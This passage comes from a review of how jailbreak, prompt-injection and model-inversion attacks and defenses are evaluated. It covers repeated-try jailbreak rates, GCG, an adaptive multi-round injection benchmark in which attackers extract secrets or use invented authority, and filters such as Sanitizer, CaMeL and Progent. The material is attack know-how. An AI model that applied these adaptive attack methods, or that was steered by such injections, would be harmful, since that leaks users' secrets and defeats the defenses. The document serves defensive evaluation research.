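Text has no agreed epsilon, or limit on the size of a perturbation, so a jailbreak may be any text. Researchers even disagree about what counts as an attack, since a model that repeats a harmful passage the user just typed gives the user no new information.

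Without a limit on the change, the number of tries matters more, and papers count tries differently. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sent 100 plainly worded harmful requests to Vicuna, an older open model, without a jailbreak. Vicuna answered 58% of them at least once in 5 tries, 83% in 15, 94% in 36 and 98% in 80. The model picks its words partly at random, so a user who keeps trying eventually gets a harmful answer. A paper that averages over tries will report a much lower rate than one that counts a request as answered if any try succeeds.

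Measuring an attack's success on a language model also requires judging whether the answers are harmful, whereas a program can check whether a classifier's label is wrong. Researchers usually use another language model as the judge. Some judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attack, even if the answer is useless. An attack can also fool the judge along with the model. If a defense uses the judge as its own filter, it will get a perfect score by definition, even on answers that the judge gets wrong.

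Gradient search is weak on text because words are discrete. A gradient describes the effect of slightly changing the numbers that represent a word, but the attacker has to replace the whole word, which may have a quite different effect. GCG, the best-known gradient attack on language models, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to optimize about 20 words or word pieces. Nasr and colleagues still found such attacks unreliable and recommend methods that work on the text directly.

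Results are also harder to reproduce, because companies update their models without announcing it. Rando and colleagues suggest that papers state whether they aim to show that a real product can cause harm or to advance understanding. Showing harm is useful even if nobody can define the harm precisely. Research meant to advance understanding should use narrow problems with exact rules, as work on small image changes did. Some researchers disagree that the new problems are harder in every way. A jailbreak defense, for example, only has to prevent a behavior in all contexts, whereas an image classifier has to give the right label in each one.

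### Attackers that learn from earlier rounds

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measures how much an attacker gains by learning from failed attempts. The benchmark, also presented at ICML 2026, has 21 scenarios. In each one, a defending model does a job such as reviewing code or summarizing a meeting, while an attacking model controls part of what it reads. The attacker sees the defender's earlier replies and can change its approach over up to 15 rounds. The defender starts afresh each round. Most of the checks for success are fixed rules, such as whether a protected password appears in the reply.

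Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, with five battles for every scenario and pair, or 945 in all.

| Defender | Attacks that succeeded in round 1 | Within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

(In the ICML abstract, Jain and colleagues give the range as 8.3% to 19.0%. The table uses the full paper.)

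Anyone who scored only the first round would have concluded that all three models were almost perfectly secure. The attack success rate was still rising at round 15, so the higher figures are not an upper limit.

More rounds also mean more attempts, so this comparison can't show whether learning helped. A separate experiment on three scenarios controlled for this by giving every attacker 15 attempts. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, and those that could not see them won none.

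In another test on three scenarios, attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time when the defender forgot each round and 31.5% when it remembered. The two rates measure different things, but assuming no memory is more cautious because an attacker can usually open a new session.

Even with fixed rules, people can disagree about what counts as a successful attack. The main rules for some scenarios don't count protected text that appears inside a refusal. When Jain and colleagues searched the whole output for such text, the success rate rose from 7.9% to 15.2% for Opus but only from 9.5% to 10.8% for GPT-5.4, which reversed their order. In some of the added cases, the model only repeated what the attacker had supplied.

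Averages also hide weaknesses specific to each model. In a larger follow-up, Opus revealed a previous user's secret in 30 of 60 battles and GPT-5.4 in 6. Gemini accepted a paper because of invented authority in 26 of 60, while Opus never did.

### Is there a baseline like tuned adversarial training?

A new CIFAR-10 defense has to beat early-stopped adversarial training on the same network and data. The nearest counterpart for language models is adversarial fine-tuning, in which developers find attacks that work and train the model to resist them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this as the basic defense against jailbreaks.

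Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, report that adversarial training made Gemini harder to attack without a noticeable loss of ability on other tasks, but that it is not enough by itself. Outsiders cannot retrain Gemini, so the defended model can't serve as a public baseline. The three trained defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke were trained on attacks prepared largely in advance. On images, PGD supplies new attacks at every training step, but text attacks are too slow and unreliable to do that without a lot of computation.

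#### Equal refusal rates

A fair comparison also has to hold constant how much each defense reduces the model's usefulness. Robust accuracy on images partly accounts for this because it counts only correct labels, but a language model can reduce the attack success rate to zero by refusing every request.

Suppose filter A blocks 90% of attacks and 5% of ordinary requests, while filter B blocks 80% of attacks and 0.5% of ordinary requests. Neither is clearly better. Most filters compute a score and block anything above a threshold, so a researcher can adjust the thresholds until both block the same share of ordinary requests, then compare how many attacks get through.

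*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) is one of the few papers that do this. It compares fine-tuned classifiers with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity, after setting each to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe beat the smallest classifier and nearly matched a larger one based on Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific questions, so equal refusal rates on ordinary conversations did not mean that all users were affected equally. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) also sets a fixed rate of false alarms, for example 10% on a standard test set, and compares its detector with a linear probe and other existing methods.

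More often, papers report a defense's side effects but don't hold them equal across the systems they compare. The original *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the unguarded model, and raised refusals by only 0.38%. However, an unguarded model is an easy baseline to beat.

Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, found two kinds of misleading comparison. Some detector papers report only how well the detector ranks attacks above clean text across all possible thresholds. Detectors that scored well on this measure still raised many false alarms or missed many attacks at the threshold actually in use. Some papers on fine-tuned defenses claimed no loss of usefulness because the defended model did as well as a similar undefended one, but both models could be equally poor. When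 Jia and colleagues measured accuracy on tasks with known answers, they found that models fine-tuned with StruQ or a related defense, SecAlign, had lost a good deal of general ability.

#### Simple defenses as baselines

Plain instructions are the simplest baseline defense. In *PISmith* (2026), a trained attacker succeeded on its first try 92% of the time against an undefended model, and 91% and 92% of the time against two defenses that only add text to the prompt. Two filters lowered the rate to 49% and 52%, but they also lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks from 74% to 63% and 55%, respectively.

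An instruction can still help with a specific weakness. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defender to distrust later additions that contradict the main material. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 of 270 to 70. Cases of invented authority fell to zero in two scenarios, but leaks of the previous user's secret stayed at 18 of 45.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest parallel to the early-stopping result. Its defense, the Sanitizer, is an ordinary language model prompted to remove suspicious instructions from whatever a tool returns. On AgentDojo, it lowered the attack success rate from 58% to 0%. CaMeL, a much more elaborate defense that runs the agent's plan in a restricted programming environment, also reached 0%, but the agent completed only 54% of ordinary tasks with CaMeL, compared with 74% with the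 Sanitizer.

The results from Bhagwatkar and colleagues show at least as much about the tests as about the defense. They claim perfect security on all four benchmarks they used, but their table lists a 16% attack success rate on one, Agent Security Bench. They blame the benchmark's scoring, and they did find a serious fault in it. The benchmark forced the attacker's tools on the agent and then counted their use as a successful attack. Without that step, the attack success rate against an agent with no defense fell from 74% to 9%.

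A stronger three-stage attack, whose last stage adapts to the defense, raised the attack success rate against the Sanitizer from 0% to 30%. Against PromptArmor, the rate rose to 75.5%, from a reported rate of under 1% on AgentDojo. The Sanitizer is therefore a sensible baseline for new defenses, although the adaptive stage had only ten rounds and a longer attack might do better.

Luo and Han compared 15 defenses, alone and in combination, and found that no single defense was best. They avoided unequal query budgets by giving every attack of a given kind the same number of queries, but they still did not tailor the attacks to each defense.

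#### Checks outside the model

Some defenses limit what an attack can achieve instead of relying on a model to recognize it. Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL and similar designs, which fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, an attack on these designs could not have succeeded. The tradeoff is that these designs suit fewer tasks.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test of Progent, which checks an agent's actions against a policy. Standard attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and an adaptive one 2.6%. The adaptive attack was a single handwritten template, so its failure is weak evidence that Progent resists adaptive attacks. Progent also cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 47.5% to 20.8% in one application and from 56.3% to 28.5% in another.

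A simple filter on the model's output can work when the goal is narrow. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested such a filter against 15,000 adaptive attacks, and nothing leaked. Every defense that relied on the model's own judgment eventually failed, the strongest after 247 to 277 rounds, so a 200-round test would have missed those failures. An output filter may not work as well against jailbreaks, because no simple rule can recognize every harmful answer.

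### Reconstructing training data

Tests that used fixed attacks have also made image classifiers seem more private than they are. In model inversion, an attacker uses a trained classifier to reconstruct its training data. If the classifier recognizes faces, the attacker adjusts the input of an image generator until the classifier assigns the generated face to a chosen person with high confidence. The generated face may resemble that person even though the attacker has never seen their photograph.

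Papers on privacy defenses usually test them with one attack at its published settings. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) replaced that attack's loss with one of two alternatives and multiplied its learning rate by ten. They also slightly changed the schedule for lowering the rate during a run, but kept the same image generator and trained classifiers. The table shows how often a separate classifier recognized the reconstructed face as the right person on FaceScrub, a set of celebrity photographs.

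| Training method | Classifier's own accuracy | Standard attack | Strongest of the three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| NegLS | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| AT-AT | 94.1% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

Leakage rose by a factor of between 1.16 and 6.59 for every method except AT-AT. NegLS had looked like the best of the study's eight practical defenses but fell to fifth. It weakens the gradients that the standard attack follows, much as gradient masking does. The ranking leaves out AT-AT because its designers deliberately made it less robust to adversarial examples to study how robustness relates to privacy.

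Against the adapted attacks, NegLS still reduced successful reconstructions by about 28 percentage points compared with no defense, though the reduction had first appeared to be 72 points. The size of this overestimate depends on the data. On CelebA, another set of faces, the adapted attacks raised leakage for NegLS only from 34.0% to 35.9%.

The CelebA results also show why privacy defenses should be compared at equal accuracy, just as filters should be compared at equal refusal rates. With RoLSS, only 7.2% of reconstructions succeeded, compared with 69.5% with no defense. But the RoLSS classifier recognized 53.7% of faces, while the undefended one recognized 84.5%.

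Measured leakage also depends on which classifier judges the reconstructions. When Smith and colleagues rescored the same reconstructions with an adversarially trained classifier, the share recognized rose from 43.0% to 90.1% for one adversarially trained target. They conclude that the usual judge understates leakage, especially for robust models. For the undefended model, however, the share fell from 82.3% to 46.3%, so the new judge does not always give a higher estimate of leakage. They do not treat either judge as ground truth.

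With the adapted attacks and the new judge, a model's robustness to adversarial examples predicted its leakage better than before, even for defenses that had seemed to be exceptions. One suggested explanation is that robust models rely on features people can see, such as the shape of the eyes, which also give an attacker more to reconstruct. Adversarial training may therefore protect a classifier's answers while exposing more of its training data. The evidence for this depends on the judge. Under the standard attack, the usual judge recognized 67.6% of faces from a model with mild adversarial training and 82.3% from the undefended one, while the adversarially trained judge recognized 93.4% and 46.3%, respectively.
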